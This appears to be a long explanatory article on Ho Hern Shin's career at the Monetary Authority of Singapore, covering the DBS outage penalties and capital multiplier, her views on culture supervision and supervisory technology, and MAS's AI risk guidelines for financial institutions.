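# Ho Hern Shin: career and responsibilities at the Monetary Authority of Singapore

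## Education, posts and appointment as Deputy Managing Director

Ho Hern Shin is a senior official at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Since 1 April 2021 she has been Deputy Managing Director (Financial Supervision), one rank below the head of the institution. She is in charge of regulating and supervising the banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment companies licensed in Singapore. She still held the post in late November 2026, when the Singapore Government Directory listed her first on its *Financial Supervision Group* page.

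The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both the country's central bank and its financial supervisor, roles that many countries divide among several agencies. According to its job notice *Assistant Director, Payments Policy Division*, MAS conducts monetary policy and manages the exchange rate, the official foreign reserves and the liquidity of the banking sector. It also monitors the soundness of banks, insurers, capital markets intermediaries, financial advisers and stock exchanges.

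The supervisory side dates from a reorganisation in 2011. MAS argued in a release on Mondo Visione, a news service for the exchange industry, that banking, insurance and capital markets business increasingly overlapped and that conglomerates were growing across all three. It therefore put one deputy managing director, then Teo Swee Lian, in charge of both prudential supervision, which covers whether a firm is financially sound, and market conduct supervision, which covers whether it deals fairly with its customers and other investors.

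At MAS, an executive director typically runs a department, such as insurance. An assistant managing director runs a group of departments, and a deputy managing director runs several groups. The managing director, Chia Der Jiun, runs the whole of MAS and sits on its board, which Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong chairs. Both men began new terms on 1 June 2026, Chia's for two years, according to another MAS release on Mondo Visione. At the start of November 2026, the Singapore Government Directory's *Monetary Authority of Singapore* page listed three deputy managing directors besides Ho: Edward Robinson for economic policy, Leong Sing Chiong for markets and development, and Jacqueline Loh for corporate development, though Loh's entry was already out of date.

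### The career up to 2021

Ho has a BSc in Monetary Economics from the London School of Economics. In 2016 she received the Public Administration Medal (Silver), a state award for public officers. Both facts come from the Singapore FinTech Festival's conference profile, *Ho Hern Shin*, which does not give the year of the degree or the reason for the medal.

The notices of Ho's promotions in 2017 and 2021 do not include the year she joined MAS, so the length of her service remains unknown. MAS does sometimes publish this detail. In a release on Mondo Visione about a later round of changes, it noted that two other senior officials, Phua Wee Ling and Wong Zeng Yi, had both joined in 2006.

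Her early posts are just as hard to date. According to MAS's March 2021 announcement, reprinted as Asia Advisers Network's *Monetary Authority of Singapore makes senior management changes* (2021), she had overseen the licensing and supervision of banks, insurance companies and payment systems. She had also overseen specialised teams that made policy and supervised firms on money laundering, technology risk and cybersecurity, and environmental risk. She had held positions in human resources and organisational development as well. A biography on the financial technology news site FF News, *Ms Ho Hern Shin, Deputy Managing Director (Financial Supervision), MAS*, adds that she headed that function "for some years".

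Neither text gives the order of these jobs or how long she held each one, which makes it hard to judge how well she knows the technology work. Going by the announcement's wording, she may have spent years working closely with the specialists who inspect banks' computer systems, or she may have overseen them among many other teams once she was already senior.

The first firm dates in Ho's career are from 2017, when she was Executive Director of the Insurance Department. On 26 October 2017, MAS announced that she would become Assistant Managing Director (Banking & Insurance) on 1 December, in a release reproduced by Mondo Visione as *Senior Management Changes At Monetary Authority Of Singapore* (2017). She took over from Chua Kim Leng, who had asked to move to an advisory position and stayed on as a special adviser to the Financial Supervision Group. Chua had run Banking & Insurance since April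 2014, according to an earlier release on Mondo Visione, and had come from one of the banking departments. The new post added banking to Ho's responsibility for insurance.

She held that job for three years and four months. MAS named her as the next Deputy Managing Director (Financial Supervision) on 5 March 2021, the date given in Central Banking's *MAS shakes up senior management*. Her predecessor, Ong Chong Tee, was leaving after more than 35 years of service, 16 of them as a deputy managing director. Ong had been in charge of supervision since September 2013, according to *Chong Tee Ong*, a profile from the regional securities industry association ASIFMA, and his cluster included Ho's Banking & Insurance Group.

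On the same day, Marcus Lim, until then Executive Director of Banking Department I, took Ho's old job, and Lim Tuang Lee moved from the personnel side of MAS to run capital markets, replacing Lee Boon Ngiap, who was departing. Two of the groups Ho oversees today therefore got new heads when she became their superior. MAS did not explain in the announcement why it picked her. In the text that Asia Advisers Network printed, Ravi Menon, then managing director, spoke only about Ong and Lee and what they had done.

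The Official Board's *Hern Shin Ho*, an entry in a commercial database of executives, lists her as a director at the Housing & Development Board, Singapore's public housing agency, since 2024. She was running financial supervision at MAS throughout that time, so this is more likely a seat on the agency's board than a job there. The festival and FF News biographies do not include it, but this is weak evidence against it because neither is clearly dated and both may be older than the appointment. Without a notice from MAS or the housing agency, the seat is plausible but unconfirmed.

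### The three groups she oversees

Ho oversees three groups, each led by an assistant managing director. She used to run one of them, Banking & Insurance. Its head, Marcus Lim, is in charge of licensing and supervising every bank, merchant bank, finance company and insurer in Singapore, according to his Singapore FinTech Festival conference profile, *Marcus Lim*. Merchant banks serve companies and investors more than ordinary savers; finance companies are smaller lenders that also take deposits. The official description in the Singapore Government Directory's *Banking and Insurance Group* entry emphasises safety and soundness, with the group monitoring individual firms to keep the financial system stable.

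The Capital Markets Group, under Lim Tuang Lee, makes policy for the financial advisory, investment, securities and futures industries and supervises the firms in them. Its aim, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *Capital Markets Group* entry, is "fair, orderly and purposeful" markets, which depend on firms' conduct as much as their solvency. According to ASIFMA's *Lim Tuang Lee*, the group also oversees the exchanges, the clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller, the central depository for securities, and the trade repository, which stores records of transactions. It also licenses broker-dealers and financial advisers.

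The third group, Policy, Payments & Financial Crime, is organised mostly by type of work and not by industry. The Singapore Government Directory's *Policy, Payments and Financial Crime Group* entry, as it stood in April 2026, names five units:

- the Prudential Policy Department, which works on the rules for financial soundness;
- the Payments Department, which supervises payment systems and the companies that provide payment services;
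- the Anti-Money Laundering Department;
- the Enforcement Department;
- the Resolution Office, which handles financial institutions in distress.

A single bank can deal with several of these at once. Its regular supervisors are in Banking & Insurance, while the staff who write prudential policy and those who take enforcement action over breaches are in the third group. Ho is the lowest-ranking official with authority over all of them.

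That third group got a new head in 2026. *Jacqueline Loh to step down as MAS deputy MD* (Tan, 2026), in the Singapore daily The Business Times, reports that on 1 October MAS announced a reshuffle of its senior staff, effective 1 November. Loh gave up corporate development to become principal adviser in the managing director's office. Loo Siew Yee, until then head of Policy, Payments & Financial Crime, succeeded Loh. Gillian Tan succeeded Loo, and Thong Leng Yeng took Gillian Tan's previous job. The reshuffle did not affect Ho's post.

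The reshuffle still affected Ho's part of MAS. Thong had been executive director of the Anti-Money Laundering Department, so the group lost its head and the head of one of its five units at the same time. Gillian Tan came from Development & International, the group that develops Singapore as a financial centre and manages MAS's foreign relations. She had also been Chief Sustainability Officer for three years, until October 2025. In Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Appoints New Chief Sustainability Officer* (2025), MAS credited her team with a plan to finance the move to a low-carbon economy. She is now responsible for prudential policy, anti-money laundering, enforcement and the supervision of payment companies.

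### Where technology risk sits

None of the three groups has technology risk in its title or official description. Technology risk is the risk of loss or disruption from failures, attacks or weaknesses in a firm's computer systems. It covers much of what can go wrong at a bank whose customers pay and save by phone. The specialists in it at MAS have moved around within the organisation.

In 2017 they belonged to the Technology Risk and Payments department. Its executive director, Tan Yeow Seng, was named MAS's first Chief Cyber Security Officer in the same announcement that promoted Ho. The role involved setting cyber resilience standards for the financial sector and ensuring that firms put them into practice.

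On 1 May 2019, MAS created a Technology Group that combined the data analytics group, MAS's own information technology department, and the Technology & Cyber Risk Supervision Department, which deals with outside firms. MAS would do better with its technical skills in one place, according to the announcement carried by the business technology magazine Frontier Enterprise. Vincent Loy came from the consultancy Accenture to lead the group. Because its work served two purposes, Loy reported to both Ong, the deputy for financial supervision, and Chia, then the deputy for corporate development.

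Under Ong, financial supervision included technology risk. ASIFMA's *Chong Tee Ong (2020 Tech and Ops)* (2020) lists oversight of firms' technology risks among the functions. A biography from ACRA (2021), the company registrar whose board Ong was about to join, says Ong oversaw Technology Risk Supervision in the last weeks before Ho took over.

Descriptions of Ho's job are narrower. Her FF News biography lists only the three groups as her current responsibilities and includes technology and cybersecurity among her earlier functions. The Singapore Government Directory's *Technology Group* entry places the group under Corporate Development, although its remit still includes strengthening "the supervision of technology risks in the financial sector". Tan also listed technology among the areas Loo would oversee from November 2026, along with personnel, finance and currency.

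Ho's formal authority over the technology risk specialists since April 2021 is unclear. Their administrative home appears to be Corporate Development, and Ho may have lost responsibility for technology risk when she took the post. However, the only evidence is an organisation chart and some short biographies. The chart shows each unit in only one place, so it would look the same if the head of the Technology Group still reported to both deputies, as in 2019. MAS's announcement of March 2021 does not mention the second reporting line.

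She is in any case responsible for supervising the banks and insurers whose systems those specialists examine. Loo, who now oversees the Technology Group, also has experience of that work, having led Banking Department I, the Insurance Department and the Capital Markets Department at various times, according to *Loo Siew Yee*, a profile by ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists. On paper, a technology failure at a bank therefore concerns two deputy managing directors. So do the outages for which MAS penalised DBS Bank and the AI Guidelines that MAS proposed for all financial institutions in November 2025.

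## Supervisory action over the DBS Bank outages

DBS Bank, the largest bank in Singapore, had repeated digital service outages between November 2021 and October 2023. MAS penalised it three times, all after Ho had taken charge of financial supervision. These penalties are the best-documented technology-risk action of her tenure, and she commented on two of them in her own name.

### The outage of November 2021

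The first outage lasted from 23 to 25 November 2021. An access server malfunctioned and customers could not log in, according to Finextra's *MAS raises DBS' capital requirement following two-day outage*. MAS allows a financial institution no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months for a critical system that affects customers. Euromoney's *DBS receives public rebuke and capital hit over digital outages* reports that this outage lasted 40 hours, ten times that limit.

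MAS announced its penalty on 7 February 2022, according to The Star's *Singapore cenbank imposes additional capital requirement on DBS* (2022). DBS had to multiply its risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.5, which meant holding about S$930 million more capital. In its release, which the trade publication The Asian Banker reprinted, MAS mainly faulted the bank for its slow recovery, which it attributed to deficiencies in how DBS managed the incident and restored its services. MAS ordered DBS to appoint an independent expert to review the incident, and DBS had to fix any problems the expert found.

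Ho did not comment in that release. Marcus Lim, who runs Banking & Insurance under her, said, without naming DBS, that MAS requires reliable systems and will act against any institution that falls short.

### How the multiplier works

A bank is funded partly by capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators set the minimum capital as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Operational risk, the risk of losses from failed systems, mistakes or fraud, does not arise from particular loans. The bank therefore uses a formula based largely on the size of its business to convert this risk into a notional amount of assets, which it adds to the total.

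The operational risk multiplier enlarges that notional amount. The minimum in Singapore is 10% of risk-weighted assets, according to DBS's *Pillar 3 and Liquidity Disclosures* (2026), so a bank with S$100 of operational risk-weighted assets needs S$10 of capital against them. With a multiplier of 1.5, the S$100 becomes S$150 and the bank needs S$15. With 1.8 it needs S$18. Only the part of the multiplier above 1 is a penalty:

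extra capital = (multiplier − 1) × ordinary requirement

MAS published the extra capital DBS had to hold but not the ordinary requirement, which can be calculated from it. A multiplier of 1.5 added S$930 million, so the ordinary requirement was about S$1.86 billion. On that base, a multiplier of 1.8 would add about S$1.49 billion, but when MAS raised the multiplier to 1.8 in May 2023, it put the total extra capital at about S$1.6 billion. The figures differ because MAS had calculated the S$930 million from DBS's accounts for September 2021, and the ordinary requirement had since grown by some 7 or 8%.

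MAS had imposed this kind of penalty on DBS before. After a similar disruption in 2010, it applied a multiplier of 1.2, worth about S$230 million. Finextra notes that the 2022 penalty was four times as large. Part of the increase came from the multiplier, as the part above 1 was two and a half times as large (0.5 against 0.2). The rest came from growth in the base to which the multiplier applied.

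| Penalty | Multiplier | Extra capital, as reported | Ordinary requirement, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.2 | S$230 million | S$1.15 billion |
| February 2022 | 1.5 | S$930 million | S$1.86 billion |
| May 2023 | 1.8 | S$1.6 billion in total | S$2.0 billion |

Descriptions of the rule are often imprecise. Even the bank's press statement, DBS (2023), describes the penalty as additional capital "amounting to 1.8 times" its operational risk-weighted assets, which, taken literally, would be more than twenty times the actual amount.

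### The disruptions of 2023 and Ho's statements

DBS's digital services had another widespread outage on 29 March 2023. The bank set up a special board committee to oversee a review by an outside expert. MAS directed that the review cover management oversight and staff competence as well as system design. On 5 May, digital services and cash machines went down for about 45 minutes, according to the Singapore news site Mothership.

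MAS raised the multiplier to 1.8 the same day. In 2022 it had taken more than ten weeks to act on a 40-hour outage. This time it acted before the review was finished, and said it might change the multiplier again once it had the results. In its release, reprinted as The Asian Banker's *MAS imposes further additional capital requirement on DBS for banking service disruption*, MAS said the causes of the two incidents appeared distinct. Two unrelated faults in five weeks are harder to blame on a single bad component, and MAS widened the review to cover the second incident.

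This time Ho made the statement, saying that DBS had fallen short of what MAS expects and that "the repeated inconvenience caused to the public is unacceptable". She said the extra capital showed how seriously MAS took the matter, and told DBS to "spare no effort" in dealing with the underlying issues.

Ho's demand was broad, but in the body of the release MAS specifically required DBS to start immediately on better monitoring, more comprehensive testing and more backup systems. None of the releases identifies who chose the 1.8 multiplier or who decided that Ho should speak instead of Lim. Having a more senior official make the statement looks like a deliberate signal, though MAS did not explain the change.

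Piyush Gupta, then chief executive of DBS, apologised. DBS quoted him as saying that customers "rightly expect more of us" and that the bank would complete the review as a matter of utmost priority and carry out all its recommendations. DBS calculated that the increase from 1.5 to 1.8 reduced its common equity tier 1 ratio, which compares the strongest form of capital with risk-weighted assets, from 14.4% to 14.1%.

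On 14 October 2023 another outage hit online banking and cash machines at DBS and POSB, its savings-bank brand, and on 20 October the payment app PayLah! went down (Mothership, 2023). MAS promised that day to investigate and take supervisory action. By then the outside review of the March failure had found shortcomings in system resilience, incident management, change management, and the governance of technology risk (East & Partners, *MAS Imposes Bans on DBS Following Distruptions*).

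On 1 November MAS left the multiplier at 1.8 and gave DBS direct orders. For six months DBS could not acquire new business ventures or change its IT systems, except for security, regulatory compliance and risk management. It also could not reduce its network of branches and cash machines in Singapore, presumably because customers use these when an app fails. Malay Mail (2023) reports that this ban would also last six months, but Central Banking's *MAS imposes further penalties on Singapore’s biggest lender* reports that it would last until MAS was satisfied with the repairs.

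Ho's second statement was milder. She said DBS had to take immediate measures to make its services reliable while continuing to invest in longer-term work. She presented the halt as help as much as punishment, saying MAS had imposed it to give the bank "the space to take the actions needed to maintain customer trust". Fintech News Singapore, which quoted her, also reported that MAS had approved the bank's repair plan and expected DBS to hold its senior management accountable for the lapses.

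MAS said the structural changes would take up to 24 months and more disruptions were possible in the meantime, according to Outlook Business' *Singapore Central Bank Wants DBS To Restore Digital Banking Services*. Gupta set aside a special budget of S$80 million for resilience, the business magazine The Edge Singapore reported. DBS's published plan included a new quality assurance team to check system changes independently, and clearer rules on who handles an incident, both within the bank and between it and its suppliers.

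The halt ended on schedule on 30 April 2024. *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays* (Ang, 2024) reports that MAS found "substantive progress" in all four areas, but the bank had not finished simplifying its systems and MAS kept the multiplier in place. Gupta said the pause had let the bank reflect on where it needed to improve. DBS (2024) promised that resuming IT changes and acquisitions would not reduce its attention to resilience.

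### Whether extra capital makes systems more reliable

Capital protects depositors if a bank loses a great deal of money, but an outage rarely threatens losses that large, and capital does not repair servers. Outages hurt customers who cannot pay and the stallholders and delivery riders who lose business as a result, as NUS FinTech Lab, a research group at the National University of Singapore, points out in an article. The article describes the capital requirement as a safeguard that MAS has creatively turned into a punishment.

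The multiplier punishes the bank by lowering shareholders' returns, because the bank cannot use capital it must hold against operational risk to support more lending or pay dividends. Unlike a fine, it leaves the capital with the bank, which can regain free use of it by improving. In April 2024, MAS said it would lift the multiplier once DBS had shown that it could keep its services available and handle disruptions effectively.

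The case for intervening is fairly strong. NUS FinTech Lab argues that customers have few other banks to choose from and will rarely switch over a one-day outage, which weakens the commercial pressure on a bank to be reliable. MAS has also imposed extra capital requirements on another large bank. In May 2022 it required OCBC to hold S$330 million more in capital after the bank responded inadequately to a wave of text-message phishing scams.

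Euromoney called the 2022 version of the penalty embarrassing but financially mild, and thought the public censure would hurt far more at a bank proud of its digital services. Later figures support the view that the financial effect was mild. DBS had S$50.7 billion of common equity tier 1 capital at the end of March 2023, as The Edge Singapore reported, so the full S$1.6 billion amounted to about 3% of it. DBS did not need to raise any money. According to *Capital management and planning*, part of DBS's annual report for 2025, the bank has since begun returning S$8 billion of surplus capital to shareholders through share buybacks and special dividends, five times the penalty. The multiplier presumably makes that surplus smaller than it would otherwise be.

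The threat of such penalties may also make banks too cautious. Any change to a banking app can break something, so a bank that fears punishment for outages may put off upgrades that its customers need. NUS FinTech Lab raises this concern but partly discounts it, because it thinks banks should be deliberate about changes anyway. In November 2023, MAS stopped DBS from making most changes, evidently because it thought the bank was not being deliberate enough.

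The sequence of events casts doubt on the multiplier's effectiveness. DBS had been under the 1.5 requirement for more than a year when its services failed in March 2023, and under the 1.8 requirement for five months when they failed in October. Rebuilding a bank's systems takes longer than five months, so the October failures are weak evidence about whether the higher figure was working. Still, it is significant that MAS did not raise it a third time. The halt dealt directly with change management, one of the weaknesses that the review had found, and MAS reported improvement by the end of it. It is impossible to separate how much of that improvement came from the halt, the outside review, the capital or embarrassment. Extra capital on its own looks like a weak remedy, more useful for keeping pressure on a bank after public attention has faded.

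### The multiplier and Ho's public role since 2024

MAS has not publicly announced an end to the multiplier, and the bank's accounts suggest that it was still in force in mid-2026. DBS reported S$41.6 billion of operational risk-weighted assets at 31 December 2025 and noted that the figure included the charges MAS had imposed for the 2023 disruptions. Six months later the total was S$41.7 billion, according to DBS's 2026 disclosures. If MAS had removed a multiplier of 1.8 in between, the total should have fallen to about S$23 billion. This is strong evidence but not proof, because DBS does not state the multiplier in either document and its figures cover the whole group, while the penalty applies to DBS Bank.

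The S$1.6 billion figure is out of date. New international capital rules took effect in Singapore in July 2024 and changed how banks calculate operational risk. *Basel III slashes $78bn in RWAs from top Singapore banks*, on the trade news site Risk.net, reports a 12.5% fall in DBS's total risk-weighted assets that quarter. If the 1.8 multiplier still applied to the whole group in June 2026, the extra capital came to about S$1.9 billion.

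Ho's November 2023 statement appears to be her last public comment on the DBS outages. Ang quotes MAS and Gupta on the April 2024 decision, but not Ho. In August 2024 MAS formed the Cyber and Technology Resilience Experts Panel, made up of 13 outside specialists. The panel first met in April 2025 and advised firms to hold unscripted rehearsals of failures and to map their dependence on suppliers. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore’s Experts Panel Proposes Ways To Enhance Technology Resilience* (2025) reports on that meeting but does not describe Ho as taking part.

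MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced a taskforce on AI-driven cyber threats in a joint release on 28 July 2026 (MAS and ABS, 2026). Ho was not the MAS official who spoke about it. *Singapore Stands Up AI Cyber Risk Taskforce* (Starling Insights, 2026) quotes Vincent Loy, the head of the Technology Group, who said that advanced AI was making cyber threats more severe and sophisticated. That fits the organisation chart, which places Loy's group under a different deputy managing director. Ho's known statements on technology failures concern the conduct of one bank she supervised, DBS, and the broader warnings about cyber risk have come from the specialists.

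## Interviews on workplace culture and the supervisor's own use of AI

Ho has spoken at greater length about workplace culture than about outages. She discussed culture on a podcast of the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. The transcript, IIF (2022), is dated 19 April 2022, ten weeks after MAS penalised DBS for the 2021 outage. The other guest was Stephen Scott, founder and chief executive of Starling, a company that develops ways to measure firms' culture.

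Her remarks also appear in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of senior supervisors' views. Starling Insights released a draft on 17 November 2025, and the finished report followed in April 2026, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Most of Ho's part is older. Many passages repeat the podcast almost word for word, and another matches the opening of her May 2021 Starling Insights article, *Culture and conduct supervision*. These passages are therefore evidence of her views in 2021 and 2022, before generative AI came into wide use.

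### Why a supervisor would examine culture

Ho described culture as "that intangible thing" that aligns employees' attitudes and behaviour with a firm's values. Employees follow policies, she said, but they also do what their bosses and colleagues will accept. This affects how they interpret rules, and it matters most where there is no rule. For instance, a bank can require its advisers to recommend suitable products, but an adviser who sees colleagues promoted for high sales will learn that sales matter more. In Ho's view, a sound culture reduces misconduct and control failures "even when the supervisor is not watching".

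She divided MAS's work on culture into three lines:

- **Promote:** MAS talks to boards and senior managers about the benefits of a good culture, listens to their difficulties and brings firms together to share solutions.
- **Monitor:** Supervisors assess written policies and procedures, but also leaders' attitudes and whether the firm rewards ethical behaviour. One warning sign is a risk control team without real power.
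- **Enforce:** MAS can issue a warning, seek a civil penalty, close a firm or refer a case for criminal prosecution.

Ho said MAS concentrated on promoting and monitoring because they can prevent serious lapses. Enforcement mostly comes afterwards, as it did at DBS.

Prevention requires some idea of what a good culture is. Ong Chong Tee, Ho's predecessor, told Starling Insights that in his time MAS had no definition it could apply equally to all firms, because their sizes and businesses differed so much. He also warned that supervisory teams with different definitions will look for different things. Ho acknowledged that MAS's methods for assessing leadership and attitudes were less mature than those for financial or money laundering risk. MAS had set up a behavioural science unit to help supervisors with this work.

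### What interviews can and cannot reveal

To monitor a firm's culture, MAS inspectors hold long conversations with many employees at every level, from those who run the business to those who control its risks and audit it. They ask what values the leaders convey and what behaviour the firm expects, then take the common themes to senior management. Ho told Starling Insights that inspectors often find that managers regularly communicate the firm's values but staff do not act on them from day to day.

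On the podcast, Scott objected that interviews cannot cover large numbers of people or produce results in real time, and that people tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Ho accepted the last point. Her solution was to take a very large sample, discard the extremes, and use technology to handle the volume.

That answers the objection about scale better than the one about honesty. If most employees slant their answers in the same direction, interviewing ten times as many gives a more precise figure with the same bias. Excluding the most extreme answers could even do harm, because an employee who describes pressure to mislead customers may be an outlier and also the only one telling the truth.

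A better check is to compare what staff say with evidence they do not control. MAS has some such evidence because it tracks complaints, disputes, misconduct cases and product revenues. Marcus Lim told Starling Insights that MAS was developing a survey-based Culture Assessment Framework to compare firms, and would adjust it over time using what it learned from the rest of its supervision. Staff can flatter their employer in a survey too, so this adjustment matters more than the larger number of answers a survey collects.

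Scott's own company instead looks for patterns in email metadata, such as sender, recipient and time, without reading the messages or identifying employees by name. Firms had told Scott they feared that analysing what employees said would damage morale.

Ho interrupted to welcome this kind of work by firms. She said MAS's supervision of culture was "way more intrusive than what we would do for any other area of risk". She justified this by saying that firms kept asking how to define and measure culture, and the discussion got no further. MAS hoped to show that culture could be measured by doing it itself. Ho wanted firms to take over the task gradually, leaving MAS to oversee them as it does for other risks.

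Employees might not find this less intrusive. Some might prefer an occasional conversation with an inspector to having their employer continuously analyse their email. A firm also has an interest in reporting that its culture is healthy, so MAS would still need to check the results.

MAS has since moved some way in the direction Ho wanted. Starling Insights' *MAS Links Culture to Risk Remediation* (2026) summarises a paper in which MAS holds boards and senior managers accountable for culture and expects them to investigate the causes of repeated failures and check whether their remedies work. The MAS paper deals mainly with firms recovering from serious incidents, but MAS encourages other firms to build the same abilities in advance.

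### The tools Ho described

According to Ho, MAS coined the word SupTech in 2017 for the technology supervisors use in their own work. The tools she described in 2022 included some already in use and one that MAS was only exploring.

MAS was exploring automatic speech recognition to transcribe recordings of staff interviews. Other software then sorts the text by topic so that inspectors can find recurring themes faster. Ho called MAS's reliance on interviews "inordinately heavy", so the tools could save a lot of time.

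One of her own remarks was transcribed incorrectly. In the IIF transcript, she names a "disempowered" risk control function as a warning sign. Starling Insights printed this as "this empowered risk control function", which nearly reverses the meaning. Whether a person or software made the error, an inspector searching transcripts for weak control teams could miss the passage, and would need to check the recording to catch the mistake.

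MAS also used software to analyse the language of the misconduct reports that firms send it. The software groups reports by words that tend to occur together (topic modelling), estimates their tone (sentiment analysis) and finds set patterns of text (regular expressions). Supervisors can see which methods wrongdoers use and when one suddenly becomes more common. For example, if five insurers each reported one forged signature in the same month, MAS could notice a pattern that no single insurer would see.

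When MAS suspects market manipulation, it often asks industry experts to assess the suspect's trades, which can take some time. In 2018 it built a system that analyses the trades automatically and estimates the likelihood of certain kinds of manipulation. Investigators use the result to decide which cases to pursue first. Ho did not name the system, but her description fits Apollo. According to Central Banking's *MAS uses machine learning to spot market manipulation*, Apollo refers suspicious trades to human experts.

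East & Partners' *MAS builds system to identify rogue trading early* (2019) reports that Apollo was 98% accurate on completed investigations that had found manipulation. Because the test used only guilty cases, it measures how often the tool catches manipulation but not how often it flags innocent trading, and a tool that flagged every trade would score 100%.

### The misconduct score

Another tool scores representatives, who sell or advise on investment products, on how likely they are to commit misconduct within a set period. The scores are based partly on each person's work experience and misconduct history. Supervisors use them to choose which transactions to examine.

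Ho said the model was a simple logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The method gives each factor a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 100%. A computer chooses the weights that best fit past records. Here is a miniature version, in which every number is invented:

total = −3 − 0.1 × (years of experience) + 2 × (past misconduct cases)

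probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718

| Invented representative | Years of experience | Past cases | Total | Probability of misconduct within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| B | 0 | 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| C | 10 | 1 | −2 | 11.9% |

Supervisors with time to check only one of the three would sensibly choose C, but about 88 out of 100 people like C would do nothing wrong that year. B's probability of doing something wrong is more than double A's only because B is new to the job.

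The records can mislead because they contain only the misconduct that somebody caught. If supervisors examine high scorers more closely, they will find more misconduct among them, and a model trained on those findings will appear accurate. Misconduct by low scorers can go unnoticed. Supervisors can reduce this problem by also checking some representatives at random. Ho said MAS had tested other factors but did not name them, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them is a stand-in for something like age.

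Ho did not address these problems in the interview or in her Starling contributions. She gave no error rates and did not say whether representatives could see or challenge their scores. Still, the tool is less worrying because it uses a simple regression, which lets a supervisor see which factor raised a score, and because the consequence Ho described was a closer look at some transactions rather than punishment.

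In October 2023, Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, told Parliament that MAS used machine learning to identify representatives at higher risk of mis-selling. Firms with more such representatives would get deeper supervision (Wong, 2023, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Use Of Artificial Intelligence*). This may be Ho's model or a successor. Either way, a firm that guesses what raises the scores has a reason to avoid hiring beginners or anyone with an old offence.

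*Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025) notes that MAS published principles in 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the financial sector's use of AI. Ho did not say whether MAS had tested the misconduct score against those principles.

### Hidden nudges on digital platforms

Ho warned that firms might use behavioural science against their customers by building "subconscious nudges" into their digital platforms to press people into buying products. Her example was a time limit for completing a transaction, which could push a customer into a hasty decision. She did not think the practice was common, but said it needed close monitoring. She referred to "the current COVID-19 environment", so the warning probably dates from around 2021.

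She did not explain how MAS would tell an unfair time limit from a legitimate one. A quoted price for a share or currency has to expire because the market moves, but a countdown on an insurance policy may serve only to hurry the buyer.

MAS has used the same insight in reverse to fight scams. Its measures include cooling periods before higher-risk transactions, which give potential victims time to reconsider (Chia, 2026, *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*).

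### AI at MAS since the interview

In 2022 Ho said it was "still early in the game" for these tools. By June 2026, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, had declared SupTech "no longer experimental", according to GFMA's *AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026).

MAS had expanded its own use of AI well before then. In the 2023 reply, Wong said that language analysis also covered social media and news, and that MAS was looking for networks of suspicious activity that might indicate money laundering. A member of Parliament had asked whether AI had led to positive outcomes, and Wong said it had produced "meaningful results" but gave no figures.

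Kenneth Gay, then head of MAS's Enterprise Knowledge Department, told a Singapore FinTech Festival panel, probably in 2024, that MAS was already using generative AI for timely updates and risk evaluations. It could, for example, help staff follow a fast-moving political or economic event. GFTN's *GenAI in Action* reports that another speaker, Susan Slocum, formerly of Australia's central bank, warned about invented answers and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Tests of three uses had suggested that the technology might not yet be reliable enough for every supervisory task.

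MAS also works on such tools with other authorities. It runs a community of 19 institutions that share code, jointly with the Singapore centre of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In June 2024 the community brought together more than 50 people for three and a half days to build prototypes. The Philippine central bank's team made an assistant that answers supervisors' questions and is meant to check banks' documents against the rules. Hoffmann and colleagues, two of whom work at MAS, list accuracy, bias and the difficulty of explaining results among the challenges, but do not report how accurate the prototypes were.

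By mid-2026, MAS had an AI Office to guide its internal use of AI. Its co-head, Jeremy Hor, oversees several teams that build generative AI and data tools, according to a speaker profile from the Point Zero Forum, a finance and technology conference. The profile does not show which of these tools, if any, Ho's supervisors use.

MAS is also testing AI that would help both banks and supervisors. It is working with the police, the government's technology agency and five banks to examine whether models trained on combined data are better at detecting scam transactions. Chia said the findings would be ready in 2027 and would help determine whether the industry should set up a shared system.

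CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS issued its AI Guidelines in October 2026. The guidelines apply to firms and do not determine how MAS should check its own models.

Ho appears to have given no more recent interview or panel talk about AI. The Singapore FinTech Festival has listed her as a speaker, but her profile there lists no session or topic. MAS has not said publicly whether its supervisors still use the misconduct score she described in 2022, or whether speech recognition ever became part of their inspections.

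## The proposed rules on AI risk in financial institutions

On 13 November 2025, MAS proposed the AI Guidelines, which set out how it expects every financial institution in Singapore to manage the risks of AI. In MAS's release, reprinted by Mondo Visione, Ho said the guidelines would make its expectations clear to firms that use AI and would "enable responsible innovation by financial institutions that implement the relevant safeguards". Two years earlier, she had similarly presented the halt on changes at DBS as a restriction that would also help the bank.

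MAS issued the final version of the rules on 7 October 2026. Firms have until October 2027 to meet the first half and until October 2028 to meet the rest.

The draft grew out of MAS's 2024 review of how key banks used AI and its discussions with financial institutions. Besides banks, it covers insurers, capital markets intermediaries and payment companies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Ho's word "proportionate" therefore matters to a small payment company, which has to work out how much of a text shaped partly by big banks' practices makes sense for it.

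MAS guidelines are not law, so a firm that ignores them commits no offence, but MAS can take this into account when it judges how risky the firm is. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters describes the draft as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but expects its detailed controls to require major compliance work.

### What the draft asked of firms

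The draft makes the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. A firm whose overall exposure is material would also need a dedicated committee from several departments, since one AI system can raise legal, security and business problems at once. This detail comes from the consultation response by the securities industry association, ASIFMA (2026).

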